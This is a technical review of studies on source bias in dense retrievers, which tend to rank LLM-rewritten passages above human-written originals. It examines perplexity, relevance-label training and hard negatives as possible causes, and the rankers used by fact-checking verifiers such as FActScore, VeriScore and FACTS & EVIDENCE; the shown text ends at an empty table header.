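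The size of the bias also casts some doubt on perplexity as the main cause. TAS-B's Relative Δ at k = 3 was −49.2% on DL19, −73.4% on TREC-COVID and only −1.9% on SCIDOCS, although the perplexity gap was nearly the same on all three datasets, between 0.41 and 0.44 at a temperature of 0. Some variation is to be expected, since the same score advantage changes more rankings when documents are nearly tied. Still, the perplexity gap alone is a poor predictor of how strong the preference will be.

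A correction based on β₂ moves human-written text up the rankings, but this also does not settle whether predictable wording causes the preference. The correction lowers the scores of low-perplexity documents, which are mostly the rewrites, so it would reduce their advantage even if the advantage had another cause.

### Why retrievers might respond to perplexity

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why a retriever built on BERT would score predictable text higher. BERT first learns to predict hidden words, and retrieval training then adjusts it to match queries with documents. They compare the gradients of the two tasks' losses, which show how each loss changes when the document's vectors change slightly.

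Let L₁ be the loss for predicting the document's words, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, and let L₂ be the relevance score with its sign reversed. The theorem states that, for a relevant document,

∂L₂/∂d = K ⊙ ∂L₁/∂d

Here d stands for the document's token vectors, K contains only positive numbers, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The two gradients therefore have matching signs. A rewrite that shifts the vectors so that every token becomes slightly more predictable also raises the relevance score.

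The proof relies on several simplifications:

- The retriever averages its token vectors. Many retrievers based on BERT instead use the vector of a special marker at the start of the text.
- The averaged vectors of a query and a relevant document point in the same direction.
- The decoder, the part that turns vectors back into words, has a single layer, and the rows of its weight matrix are at right angles to each other and have length 1. BERT's real decoder has two layers, so this can't be checked directly.
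- Retrieval training leaves the encoder, which turns words into vectors, as the exact inverse of the decoder.

The last condition, that the decoder recovers every word perfectly, can't be exactly true in the cases that matter here, because every document would then have the lowest possible perplexity and a rewrite could not be more predictable than its original. The condition can hold only approximately, and the theorem sets no threshold for how close the approximation must be. Applying the result to rewrites also requires the two texts to align token by token and differ only slightly, but real rewrites often replace whole phrases and change the length.

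The theorem also does not account for how negatives affect what retrievers learn to score highly, because L₂, unlike the contrastive loss used in practice, has no term for them.

To check the theory, Wang and colleagues attached BERT's original word-predicting layers to the trained retrievers. The combined models still predicted text fairly well, and the retrievers that predicted it better generally had higher NDCG, with Contriever as the exception. This suggests that retrieval training preserves much of what BERT learned about language. The result makes the proposed mechanism plausible, but it doesn't show that a retriever scores the more predictable of two passages higher.

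### Comparing originals and rewrites pair by pair

Xion and Nejdl tested this more directly. They argue that averages over a collection can hide what happens within each pair, and that BERT's perplexity may not reflect how predictable a text is to a retriever after further training. So they, too, attached a word-predicting layer from BERT to each trained retriever and measured perplexity with the combined model.

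For each query, one test compared the relevant human-written passage with its rewrite. Perplexity and relevance agreed if the passage with lower perplexity also got the higher relevance score. The agreement rate should be about 50% if perplexity did not affect the scores, and well above that if lower perplexity raised them. For the Contriever and E5 retrievers, at various stages of training, the rates were close to 50% and often below it. On SciFact, the rate was 42.2% for Contriever and 46.1% for the version trained on MS MARCO.

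Xion and Nejdl conclude that perplexity doesn't explain the bias. They give no margins of error, but with SciFact's 300 claims, chance alone could shift a rate by about six percentage points in either direction. The 46.1% rate is therefore compatible with no relationship, and 42.2% suggests a slight preference for the less predictable passage. Neither rate fits the idea that retrievers favour text that is predictable to them.

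A defender of the perplexity explanation could reply that the test measured perplexity badly. The word-predicting layer was trained on vectors from the original BERT, and further training changes those vectors. If the layer no longer works properly on the changed vectors, its perplexity values will be partly noise, which pushes the agreement rate towards 50% even if predictable wording does matter.

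The figures give this reply some support. When the MS MARCO version of Contriever ranked a relevant SciFact abstract first, it was the rewrite about 56% of the time. If nearly all rewrites had lower perplexity than their originals, the agreement rate should have been roughly that high, because this retriever tends to favour rewrites. It was 46.1%, which suggests that many rewrites scored as less predictable than their originals, although rewrites were more predictable on average under BERT and all the newer language models. Either training had changed which text is predictable to the retriever, or the added layer was decoding the retriever's vectors incorrectly.

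The same doubt applies to Wang and colleagues' check, which used a similar combination. Contriever was the one retriever that didn't fit their pattern. Repeating the agreement test with perplexity from the original BERT would help settle the question. The current test is evidence against the idea that retrievers favour text that is predictable to their own models. It is weaker evidence on whether they favour features that make text predictable to language models in general.

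### Perplexity and scores across 57.6 million pairs

Huang and colleagues used a much larger sample of about 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, scored by five retrievers with relevance supervision. They put the scores for each query on a common scale and correlated them with the documents' perplexity under Llama 3. The correlations were −0.033 for ANCE, −0.030 for RetroMAE, −0.023 for DRAGON, −0.022 for TAS-B and −0.021 for coCondenser.

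All five correlations have the sign that the perplexity explanation predicts, and all are statistically significant. But with so many pairs, even a tiny correlation is significant, and perplexity accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. On MS MARCO, the rewrites' perplexity was 0.27 standard deviations lower. If the relationship were linear, with ANCE's correlation, that difference would raise a rewrite's score by less than 0.01 standard deviations, enough to change the order only when two passages are almost tied.

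These correlations may understate the effect of wording between an original and its rewrite, though. In a sample this large, most documents presumably have little to do with their query, so differences in topic account for most of the variation in scores. An original and its rewrite share a topic, so a small effect of wording could matter much more. The correlations could also overstate the effect if clearly written passages tend to be both more predictable and more relevant.

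Huang and colleagues' published averages allow another rough check. If predictable wording drives the preference, the retrievers should favour the rewrites most in the collections where rewriting lowered perplexity most. Across the 12 collections, the percentage drop in perplexity under Qwen3-8B correlates at about 0.4 with the five retrievers' average preference (ΔNDSR@5 with its sign reversed). Excluding the COVID-19 collection raises the correlation to nearly 0.8, but there is no good reason to exclude it. That collection shows the strongest preference, even though rewriting lowered its perplexity by only 11%, the second-smallest drop.

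The percentage drop in length correlates more strongly, at about 0.75 across all 12 collections. Twelve data points are too few to show which feature matters more, and the collections with the largest drops in perplexity tend to be ones that Llama 2 shortened a lot. The test with lengthened rewrites also showed that length can't be the whole explanation. Still, the comparison suggests that perplexity is only one of several differences that could raise a rewrite's score.

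### What survives of the explanation

There is strong evidence that rewrites are more predictable than their originals, since measurements with BERT, Llama 3 and Qwen3-8B all give this result on average. There is also reasonable evidence that retrievers trained on relevance labels tend to score predictable text slightly higher. The temperature experiment and the five correlations all support this, but the apparent strength of the relationship varies greatly among them.

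It is much less clear that low perplexity causes the preference. The regression would give a negative estimate no matter what made the rewrites score higher, and the gradient argument relies on conditions that real retrievers meet only loosely. Low perplexity may have some effect of its own, but it may also be a marker for other features, such as plainer phrasing or less incidental detail.

Wang and colleagues believe that retrievers learned to rank low-perplexity text higher by training on human-written text, before large language models were common. If so, a conventionally worded page by a human author should also rank above an oddly worded one with the same content, and a machine-written page could lose its advantage if its style is unusual. The evidence retrieved to verify a claim would then tend towards predictable wording, and machine-written pages would benefit only to the extent that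 their wording is predictable.

Predictable wording can't produce the preference on its own. A passage has the same perplexity under BERT whichever retriever scores it, but in Huang and colleagues' comparison, only the retrievers trained with relevance supervision consistently favoured the rewrites. That difference must come from the retrievers and how they were trained.

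## Whether retrieval training teaches the preference

The rival explanation is that retrievers learn the preference from their training data. On this view, a retriever has no settled preference until it is trained on relevance labels, and it learns one then because the passages people mark as relevant happen to resemble machine-written text. Two studies from 2026 examined this idea by comparing retrievers with and without this training.

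### Before and after MS MARCO

Every dense retriever in the first source-bias experiments had already trained on MS MARCO, so those experiments couldn't separate the effect of MS MARCO's relevance labels from that of the models' other properties. In an ECIR 2026 paper, Xion and Nejdl therefore chose four retrievers that each had a usable earlier version not trained on relevance labels. Contriever's earlier version was trained on Wikipedia and web pages, and E5's on pairs of related texts from the web. Those of two AugTriever variants, TQGen+ and Hybrid-All, were trained on passages paired with automatically generated queries.

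Contriever already had a published version trained on MS MARCO, and Xion and Nejdl trained the other three models in one pass through the dataset. They then ranked the original SciFact and NQ320K passages against Llama 2's rewrites, as in the first experiments. The table gives Relative Δ at k = 1 before and after MS MARCO training, followed by the percentage of queries for which the first result was relevant, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

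| Test set | Retriever | Relative Δ before | Relative Δ after | Relevant first, before | Relevant first, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Contriever | +19.9 | −25.5 | 50.4 | 55.0 |
| SciFact | E5 | −117.2 | −37.7 | 25.6 | 23.0 |
| SciFact | AugTriever TQGen+ | −11.3 | −75.9 | 46.0 | 9.7 |
| SciFact | AugTriever Hybrid-All | +8.4 | −71.4 | 47.4 | 9.3 |
| NQ320K | Contriever | +17.7 | −22.6 | 43.1 | 58.4 |
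| NQ320K | E5 | +51.0 | −17.2 | 52.9 | 24.5 |
| NQ320K | AugTriever TQGen+ | −95.6 | +7.4 | 29.5 | 18.5 |
| NQ320K | AugTriever Hybrid-All | −91.3 | −5.3 | 39.0 | 17.9 |

Retrievers trained without relevance labels did not share a preference. Contriever favoured human-written text on both datasets, while E5 strongly favoured machine-written text on one and human-written text on the other. After training on MS MARCO, seven of the eight results showed a preference for machine-written text.

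Xion and Nejdl conclude that this training "consistently shifts the rankings toward LLM-generated text", but their table supports a weaker claim. Five of the eight figures moved towards machine-written text and three moved away from it, including TQGen+ on NQ320K, which went from −95.6% to a slight preference for the human originals. The average hardly changed, moving from −27% to −31%, but the range narrowed considerably, from between −117% and +51% before training to between −76% and +7% after it.

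The last two columns also cast doubt on much of the comparison. Training on MS MARCO normally improves a retriever, and it did improve Contriever, but the three models that Xion and Nejdl trained themselves all got worse, some drastically. After training, TQGen+ ranked a relevant abstract first for only 29 of the 300 SciFact claims, the rewritten version in 20 cases and the original in 9. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time, so the −75.9% is weak evidence by itself.

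Something in Xion and Nejdl's set-up probably lowered E5's performance from the start. In their test, its early version found a relevant first result for only a quarter of the SciFact claims, yet it came second among 13 retrievers on that dataset when Huang and colleagues tested it. Huang and colleagues also trained it on MS MARCO, and its average NDCG@5 over 14 datasets rose from 0.53 to 0.58. Contriever is therefore the most trustworthy case in the table, and it switched from favouring human-written text to favouring machine-written text on both datasets.

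### Thirteen retrievers in three groups

In the broader comparison by Huang and colleagues, only the five retrievers trained with relevance labels consistently favoured machine-written text. Three of the others, Contriever, the early version of E5 and the sentence-embedding model SimCSE, were trained without relevance labels. The remaining five were general-purpose embedding models, which are trained on several tasks at once, such as search, clustering and judging similarity.

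Most of the general-purpose models had no consistent preference for machine-written text. BCE favoured human-written text on 12 of the 14 datasets, with an average of +0.20, and BGE split evenly. But GTE favoured machine-written text on 13 datasets, with an average of −0.07, not far from the supervised group's −0.10.

The groups also overlap. Huang and colleagues count the released version of E5 as general-purpose, but Xion and Nejdl point out that its training mixture includes MS MARCO. E5's average over the 14 datasets was about +0.01. Relevance labels evidently don't always produce the preference when mixed with other training data, though GTE has the preference despite its broad mixture. Models from different groups also differ in their starting networks and much of their data, so comparing the groups can't isolate the effect of the labels.

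Huang and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled test, training the three label-free retrievers on MS MARCO with the same loss and settings. Here the training did improve retrieval. Average NDCG@5 rose from 0.45 to 0.52 for Contriever and from 0.26 to 0.49 for SimCSE, and E5 also improved. Machine-written text had the advantage in 16 of the 42 combinations of retriever and dataset before training and in 38 afterwards. The average ΔNDSR@5 went from +0.06 to −0.09. Repeating the training with two other random seeds gave preferences of similar size.

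This is the best evidence that MS MARCO training can create the preference, since each retriever serves as its own control. When Huang and colleagues used the lengthened rewrites, the trained E5 and SimCSE still favoured machine-written text, by 0.06 and 0.05 on average, but the trained Contriever had no average preference left (+0.01).

### A pull from both sides

As with Xion and Nejdl's figures, the direction of change depends on the retriever's initial preference. In the test by Huang and colleagues, 34 of the 42 results moved towards machine-written text and eight moved away from it. All eight had started with negative scores, which indicate a preference for machine-written text. On HotpotQA, for example, Contriever went from a clear preference (−0.273) to almost none (−0.004).

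All 26 results that initially favoured human-written text moved towards machine-written text, and their average fell from +0.16 to −0.07. Of the 16 that initially favoured machine-written text, eight moved in each direction, and their average barely changed, from −0.11 to −0.12.

The early versions' preferences were inconsistent but not mild, although Huang and colleagues describe them as mild or inconsistent. Ignoring direction, the average size of ΔNDSR@5 fell after training from 0.14 to 0.09 for Contriever, from 0.12 to 0.11 for E5 and from 0.18 to 0.09 for SimCSE.

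MS MARCO training therefore seems to replace retrievers' differing preferences with a shared, fairly mild preference for machine-written text, rather than push every retriever towards such text by a fixed amount. Some convergence is expected when different models go through the same training, but why they converge on a preference for machine-written text rather than on no preference still needs an explanation. The results also suggest that a retriever without relevance supervision isn't a neutral alternative, since on a given collection it could favour either human-written or machine-written text, and its preference could well be stronger.

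### How relevance labels could reward a style

Huang and colleagues propose that retrievers learn the preference from the passages that MS MARCO's editors marked. These passages often come from the main text of edited pages, such as news articles, encyclopedia entries and product pages, while the rest of the collection also contains forum posts, boilerplate and fragments of lists and tables. A retriever trained to score marked passages above unmarked ones could therefore lower its loss a little by scoring polished text higher, whatever the query.

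Huang and colleagues compared the marked passages with all the others to see whether such a difference exists. The marked passages had lower perplexity, by 0.21 standard deviations, and slightly rarer words, by 0.05 standard deviations. Llama 2's rewrites differ from their originals in the same two ways, by 0.27 and 0.15 standard deviations. Marked passages also had lower perplexity in every other Cocktail collection where the comparison was possible.

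These differences are small. If both measures followed a bell curve, a random marked passage would have lower perplexity than a random unmarked one about 56% of the time, and rarer words about 51% of the time, so word rarity alone is hardly a usable cue. The comparison also includes every unmarked passage, but training commonly uses negatives that a search model picked for their similarity to the query. The gap for those negatives could be larger or smaller.

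To capture features that are harder to measure than perplexity and word rarity, Huang and colleagues used the retrievers' own vectors. They subtracted each original's vector from its rewrite's vector and averaged the differences over a collection. The result is a "machine direction", the average shift that rewriting causes. They also subtracted the vectors of negatives found by BM25 from those of passages marked relevant in MS MARCO, and averaged these differences to get a "relevance direction". Because this average covers many queries, it shouldn't reflect any single topic.

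Huang and colleagues then calculated the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. For random vectors of 768 numbers, the cosine falls between −0.11 and +0.11 in 99.7% of cases. The cosine exceeded that range for most collections, though for a few it was close to the edge or inside the range. As a further check on the retriever DRAGON, they randomly swapped which text in each pair counted as machine-written and recalculated the alignment 1,000 times, and none of the random versions matched the real alignment.

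On average, then, rewriting a passage makes its vector slightly more like that of a typical relevant passage, but the effect varies a lot between passages. In the FEVER collection, the cosine between a single passage's shift and the collection's machine direction averages only 0.15. For an entry called "Infinity Watch" it is −0.22, which means rewriting shifted that passage somewhat against the machine direction. A shift towards the relevance direction also raises a passage's score only if the query's vector points partly in that direction. This seems to be common, because removing the machine direction from passage vectors weakens the preference.

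### Splitting the score into meaning and style

Huang and colleagues also show mathematically how a style could enter the relevance score. With the contrastive loss, unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the score, the best possible score for a query q and document d is

score(q, d) = log [ P(d | q, positive) / P(d | q, negative) ] + constant for q

The score is high for documents that turn up more often as positives for that query than as negatives. Now describe each document by its meaning m and its "artifacts" a, features such as fluency that don't determine whether it answers the query. The rules of probability split the ratio into two parts:

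score(q, d) = log [ P(m | q, positive) / P(m | q, negative) ] + log [ P(a | q, m, positive) / P(a | q, m, negative) ] + constant for q

The first term depends only on meaning. The second is zero if, among passages with the same meaning, positives and negatives have the same mix of styles. Suppose 60% of these positives are fluent but only 50% of the negatives are. A fluent passage then gains log(0.6/0.5), or 0.18, and a clumsy one loses 0.22. A fluent rewrite of a clumsy original therefore scores 0.41 higher than the original despite having the same meaning.

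The derivation shows that the best score will include style whenever style helps to separate positives from negatives of the same meaning, but not that MS MARCO meets that condition. The measured gaps in perplexity and word rarity are between passages that weren't matched for meaning, so part of them may come from subject matter. An encyclopedia entry and a forum post, for example, usually differ in content as well as style. Real retrievers must also express the score as a dot product and learn from limited data, so they can only approximate the best score.

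### Changing only the negatives

The formula makes a testable prediction. If the negatives come from the same pool as the positives, the two should have about the same style, and the preference should mostly disappear. Huang and colleagues trained BERT retrievers on MS MARCO with three choices of negatives, keeping the network, the form of the loss and the number of training steps the same.

In one version, the negatives for each query were passages marked as relevant to other queries in the same batch. The standard version added one unmarked hard negative per query, drawn from the whole collection. A third version used only the hard negative. The table shows averages over 14 datasets for these three versions and a fourth that served as a control.

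| Negatives used in training | ΔNDSR@5 | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Marked passages from the same batch | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| Marked passages and one hard negative | −0.097 | 0.493 |
| One hard negative only | −0.109 | 0.487 |
| Hard negatives found among marked passages | −0.023 | 0.478 |

When the retriever was trained with marked passages only, its preference for machine-written text was about three quarters smaller than in the standard version. It favored human-written text on seven of the 14 datasets and machine-written text on the other seven. Training with hard negatives brought the preference back on nearly every dataset. The versions ranked in the same order by strength of preference with three random seeds, although the two that used hard negatives from the whole collection were almost equal.

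The fourth version tests whether the difficulty of hard negatives, rather than their style, causes the preference. BM25 again retrieved passages similar to the query, but only from those marked as relevant to other queries. The average preference stayed at −0.023. The pool that the negatives come from seems to matter most.

The version with the weaker preference was also worse at retrieval. Average NDCG@5 was 0.475 with marked passages only, compared with 0.493 in the standard version. The loss was concentrated in a few datasets. The score was 0.640 instead of 0.706 on DL19, a set of web searches, and 0.350 instead of 0.418 on a collection of arguments. There was no loss on MS MARCO's own test queries, and scores rose slightly on four datasets.

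This experiment changes the suspected cause directly, which makes it stronger evidence than the differences in perplexity or the vector directions. But it doesn't identify the feature that retrievers learn to score higher. Marked and unmarked passages may differ in length, layout, topic or type of website, and any of these could be that feature. Hard negatives from the smaller pool of marked passages are probably less similar to the query, so the control doesn't keep difficulty quite constant. Changing the pool also changes how many of the negatives answer the query.

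Two results suggest that the style of marked web passages isn't the whole cause. On the COVID-19 collection, ΔNDSR@5 was still −0.182 with marked passages only and −0.158 in the control. The early versions of Contriever and E5, which had not yet been trained on labels, also favoured machine-written text on this collection.

The other result comes from DPR, Karpukhin and colleagues' dense retriever, in a version trained only on Natural Questions. It favoured the rewrites on all 14 datasets, with an average of −0.263, more than twice the supervised group's average. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the preference isn't specific to MS MARCO. But DPR's training passages all came from Wikipedia, so the negatives included no forum posts or web boilerplate. A contrast between edited pages and raw web text therefore can't have produced such a strong preference, and some subtler difference,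 or another cause, must have contributed.

An earlier version of the paper, titled *Data, Not Model*, traced source bias to retrieval datasets "rather than the models themselves". In the latest version, Huang and colleagues call relevance supervision "a plausible contributor to source bias, rather than its sole cause", a more cautious claim that fits their evidence better.

### Training on machine-written passages

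People wrote most or all of the training passages in all of these experiments. Xion and Nejdl also trained retrievers on machine-written passages. Starting from the same four label-free retrievers, they trained one set on the human-written passages of SciFact or NQ320K and another on Llama 2's rewrites of those passages, with the same queries, relevance labels and training settings. The table gives Relative Δ at k = 1, in percent, on the dataset used for training.

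| Retriever | SciFact, human text | SciFact, machine text | NQ320K, human text | NQ320K, machine text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | −16.5 | −57.1 | +96.4 | −49.7 |
| E5 | −10.0 | −16.7 | +43.7 | −5.7 |
| AugTriever TQGen+ | +17.1 | −24.5 | +46.4 | +16.1 |
| AugTriever Hybrid-All | −10.2 | −54.8 | +32.6 | −3.6 |

In all eight comparisons, the retriever trained on machine-written text favoured such text more than the one trained on human-written text did, by 49 percentage points on average. The most striking case is Contriever on NQ320K. When it ranked a relevant passage first, that passage was the human-written original 74% of the time after training on human-written passages, but the machine-written rewrite 62% of the time after training on rewrites. The two trained retrievers ranked a relevant passage first for a similar share of questions (56% and 59%), so the training text changed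 which version of a passage ranked first without much effect on how well the retriever worked.

This result is more convincing than the one for MS MARCO, because each pair of retrievers differs only in whether people or a machine wrote the training passages. One comparison looks unreliable, though. TQGen+ returned a relevant first result for 58% of the NQ320K questions after training on machine-written text but only 33% after training on human-written text, and the wording of the passages seems unlikely to cause such a large gap.

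The mechanism proposed by Huang and colleagues doesn't obviously explain this result. Xion and Nejdl describe their training data as pairs of queries and passages, so the negatives were presumably the other passages in the batch. When all of the passages are machine-written, their source can't separate positives from negatives, so the style term doesn't train the retriever to score machine-written text higher. A simpler possibility is that the retriever learns to match queries to passages in one style and does this less well in another.

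Familiarity would also explain the preference for human-written text after training on the human NQ320K passages, but not the SciFact results, where three of the four retrievers slightly favoured the rewrites after training on human abstracts. Xion and Nejdl leave open why training on some human-written collections produces a preference for human-written text and training on others doesn't.

The contrast with DPR is harder to explain. Both experiments trained retrievers on human-written Wikipedia passages and Natural Questions queries, yet DPR favoured machine-written text everywhere. A difference in negatives may be one reason. The original DPR recipe adds a hard negative from BM25 for each question, and hard negatives strengthened the preference for machine-written text in the MS MARCO experiment. This is only a guess, because the two retrievers also started from different networks and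 used passages of different lengths.

The familiarity effect might apply only to the exact passages a retriever trained on, not to machine-written text in general. Xion and Nejdl tested each retriever on the collection that supplied its training passages, and up to 27% of that collection could have appeared in training. Training a retriever on one collection's rewrites and testing it on another's would show whether the preference extends to passages it never trained on.

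### How common machine-written training data is

If the preference carries over, it matters for current retrievers because many of them train on synthetic data. *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025) describes MTEB, the standard benchmark for embedding models, as "largely dominated" by models that use at least some synthetic data. Adding about 500,000 synthetic examples from a Llama 3.1 model raised one embedding model's average MTEB score from 65.4 to 66.9.

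However, "synthetic" can mean two things, as the survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) explains. A language model may write only the queries, or it may write the passages too. Xion and Nejdl didn't change the queries, so their result applies to machine-written passages.

Synthetic training data for search often pairs machine-written queries with existing documents. For *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), Alibaba's team made about 150 million synthetic training pairs and kept about 12 million for the supervised stage. For the search task, a language model read existing documents and wrote queries that a likely reader might ask. *Conventional Contrastive Learning Often Falls Short* (2025) and *Study on LLMs for Promptagator-Style Dense Retriever Training* (2025) also generate queries for existing passages, up to 100,000 per collection. Some of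 the existing documents may be machine-written, but this method doesn't add any.

It is unclear how training on machine-written queries affects source bias. The early AugTriever models learned from automatically generated queries, and their Relative Δ ranged from +8.4% to −95.6%. These results show no consistent pattern, and there are too few models to settle the question.

In the recipe from *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders*, a language model invents a task, then writes a query, a relevant passage and usually a hard negative that is only superficially relevant. If the model writes both passages, the retriever can't tell them apart by source. But some hard negatives come from existing text. When the positive is machine-written and the negative is human-written, the retriever can lower its loss by rewarding machine-written style directly. This is where the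 mechanism of Huang and colleagues should have its strongest effect. Training mixtures also contain ordinary human-written data, which might offset this. Xion and Nejdl's experiment used passages entirely from one source or the other, so it doesn't show the effect of such a mixture.

A model can also be trained on synthetic data more than once. The models that *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (2026) trains further on synthetic data include the largest Qwen3 embedding model, which had already trained on millions of synthetic pairs. Each round of training may change a retriever's preference, so the only way to find out what a verifier's ranker prefers is to test the version it uses.

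## Which rankers verifiers use, and whether they share the preference

The argument's second premise is that the rankers in real verifiers also favour machine-written text. Testing this requires knowing which ranker a verifier uses and what candidates it ranks, because a ranker can favour a machine-written page over a human-written one only if both are among its candidates. In several well-known verifiers, the neural ranker never ranks machine-written pages against human-written ones.

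### One Wikipedia article at a time

FActScore's automatic checker searches a copy of English Wikipedia from April 2023. Min and colleagues split the articles into passages of up to 256 tokens. For each atomic fact, a dense retriever called GTR picks five passages from the article about the person in the biography. Because GTR searches only that article, a preference for machine-written text could change the evidence only if the article mixed human and machine writing, which was probably rare a few months after ChatGPT's release.

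The choice of ranker also made little difference. When Min and colleagues replaced GTR with BM25, the checker's F1 score changed by at most 0.6 points out of 100. Both rankers may well have returned most of a person's article when it was short, because five passages can hold up to 1,280 tokens.

One version of the checker adds a second method, which hides each word of the fact in turn and uses BM25 to help estimate how probable the hidden word is. This version marks a fact as supported only if both methods do, so a passage that GTR ranks highly can't by itself cause a fact to be wrongly marked as supported.

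Searching a single article can miss evidence found elsewhere, though. Min and colleagues took 30 facts from ChatGPT's biographies of obscure people that Wikipedia did not support and searched the whole web for them. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir listed on Google Books. A checker limited to Wikipedia counts such facts as errors, and it can't check claims about subjects Wikipedia doesn't cover. Later verifiers search the web, which exposes them to far more machine-written text.

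### Google chooses the pages

VeriScore sends each claim to Google through Serper, a service that passes Google's results to other programs. Song and colleagues report that SAFE, a verifier published by Wei and colleagues in 2024, does the same. VeriScore has no ranker of its own, so any preference between human-written and machine-written pages would have to come from Google's system, which orders the pages and picks the snippets VeriScore receives.

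FACTS & EVIDENCE also searches Google through Serper, but it then downloads the pages. An embedding model, jina-embeddings-v3, finds the sentence in each page that best matches the claim, and the tool keeps that sentence and its neighbours. The model only compares sentences within the same page, so it can't rank one website above another.

| Verifier | Collection | Chooses between pages | Chooses text within a page | Text read for each claim |
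|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Wikipedia, April 2023 | no choice, one article per person | GTR | five passages |
| VeriScore | open web | Google | Google | up to ten titles and snippets |
| FACTS & EVIDENCE | open web | Google | jina-embeddings-v3 | one or more excerpts per page |

Choosing text within a page matters much more in FACTS & EVIDENCE than in FActScore. A dense model nearly doubled BM25's F1 score at this step. Boonsanong and colleagues also tried a DistilBERT model trained on MS MARCO, which scored between the two, and a Snowflake embedding model, which did about as well as Jina's. The ranker probably matters so much because the tool keeps only a short excerpt from a long web page and can easily miss the relevant sentence.

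Source bias could affect this step on pages with mixed authorship. In a forum thread where one user has pasted a chatbot's answer, for example, an embedding model with the preference might select that answer over a person's reply. The tool lets users exclude types of source, such as blogs or social media, but these categories apply to the website, so they wouldn't separate the two replies.

Boonsanong and colleagues also compared their tool with an older kind of checker, in which the MS MARCO version of Contriever, a neural retriever, finds a Wikipedia document and ChatGPT uses it as evidence to look for errors in the text. This version of Contriever favoured the rewrites in both of Xion and Nejdl's tests. The checker therefore relies on a retriever that prefers machine-written text, at least for documents like those in the tests, although the Wikipedia collection it searches probably contains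 less of that text than the open web does.

### Search inside a training loop

Chen and colleagues based their reward on VeriScore. A reward of this type also depends on Google's ranking, unless its developers replace the search. Because verifiers that serve as rewards have to be fast, an obvious replacement would be a retriever over a stored collection, and the retriever would then choose between documents.

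VeriScore runs a separate search for each claim. The reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* instead uses one set of documents retrieved for the prompt and the whole answer, according to the formal description in *Only Say What You Know*. The same ranking therefore determines the evidence for every claim in the answer, so a biased ranking could affect many claims at once.

*Veri-R1* uses reinforcement learning to train a verifier while it works with a search engine. This improved joint accuracy by up to 30% and doubled the evidence score. A verifier trained this way could learn to phrase its queries to suit the ranker it trains with. If that ranker has a source preference, the learned queries might strengthen or weaken it, so a test with ordinary queries could overstate or understate the preference in the finished system.

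### Dense retrievers on fact-checking collections

The closest laboratory evidence comes from the three fact-checking collections in the comparison by Huang and colleagues. SciFact has 300 claims, FEVER has 6,666, and Climate-FEVER has 1,535 about the climate. Claims in FEVER and Climate-FEVER are checked against Wikipedia passages. The table gives ΔNDSR@5 for ten of the 13 retrievers, with † marking values that differ significantly from zero. The last column gives the average NDCG@5 on the three collections.

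| Retriever | Training | FEVER | Climate-FEVER | SciFact | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | relevance labels | −0.200† | −0.314† | −0.025 | 0.52 |
| TAS-B | relevance labels | −0.029† | −0.083† | −0.058† | 0.58 |
| coCondenser | relevance labels | −0.037† | −0.153† | −0.049† | 0.55 |
| RetroMAE | relevance labels | −0.010† | −0.105† | −0.048† | 0.60 |
| DRAGON | relevance labels | −0.043† | −0.091† | −0.041† | 0.61 |
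| BGE | general-purpose | +0.040† | −0.038† | +0.011 | 0.67 |
| BCE | general-purpose | +0.306† | +0.642† | +0.015 | 0.50 |
| GTE | general-purpose | −0.027† | −0.080† | −0.079† | 0.68 |
| E5 | general-purpose | +0.031† | +0.215† | +0.004 | 0.63 |
| M3E | general-purpose | +0.031† | +0.123† | −0.206† | 0.49 |

The five retrievers trained on relevance labels mostly showed a small preference for machine-written text. On FEVER, machine-written passages made up 60% of the weighted top five for ANCE and 50.5% to 52% for the other four. On SciFact, they made up 51% to 53%. The preference was stronger on Climate-FEVER, where their share ranged from 54% for TAS-B to 66% for ANCE.

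General-purpose models differed in whether they favoured machine-written or human-written text. On Climate-FEVER, GTE gave 54% of the weighted top five to machine-written passages, while E5 and BCE gave 61% and 82% to human-written ones. Switching a verifier from GTE to E5 would therefore reverse the preference, even with nothing else changed. The preference also depended on the collection, as M3E favoured human-written text on Climate-FEVER and machine-written text on SciFact.

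A retriever that strongly prefers human-written text can still retrieve poorly. BCE, a bilingual model, had this preference and one of the lowest average NDCG scores in the table. The two best retrievers, GTE and BGE, scored almost the same, but GTE favoured machine-written text on all three collections, while BGE was close to neutral on average. On these collections, a developer could avoid most of the preference by choosing BGE over GTE, with little loss of retrieval quality, though BGE favoured machine-written text on some of the other datasets.

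Fine-tuning can undo such a choice. After Contriever, SimCSE and the early version of E5 were trained on MS MARCO, eight of their nine results on these collections favoured machine-written text, and the ninth was 0.000.

The 13 retrievers do not include most of the rankers that the verifiers use, such as GTR, jina-embeddings-v3 and Snowflake's model. TAS-B is a useful stand-in for the DistilBERT model that Boonsanong and colleagues tested, because it is also a DistilBERT network trained on MS MARCO. The general-purpose retrievers are not a reliable guide to Jina's model, because their results conflict. The Climate-FEVER results are also weakened by a limit of 32 tokens that Huang and colleagues set on queries. Claims in that collection average 20 words, so the retrievers probably received only the beginning of some longer ones.

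### Lexical search when a model writes the claim

BM25 favoured human-written text in the first source-bias experiments, which might suggest that lexical search would protect a verifier. The six researchers who studied relevance supervision had earlier tested BM25 and three other lexical methods on eight datasets in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Llama 3 rewrote the documents and GPT-4 rewrote the queries, so each search could start from a human-written or machine-written query.

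Their measure, ΔMASR, compares how high human-written and machine-written documents rank in the top 200 results. At each position with a human-written document, it calculates the share of human-written documents up to that point, then averages these shares. It does the same for machine-written documents, subtracts the machine average from the human average, and divides the result by the sum of the two. If the first four results are human, machine, human and machine, the human average is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83 and the machine average is (1/2 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.50. ΔMASR is then 0.33 / 1.33, or +0.25. Positive values mean that human-written text ranks higher.

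| Lexical method | FEVER, human-written claim | FEVER, GPT-4's version | Climate-FEVER, human-written claim | Climate-FEVER, GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
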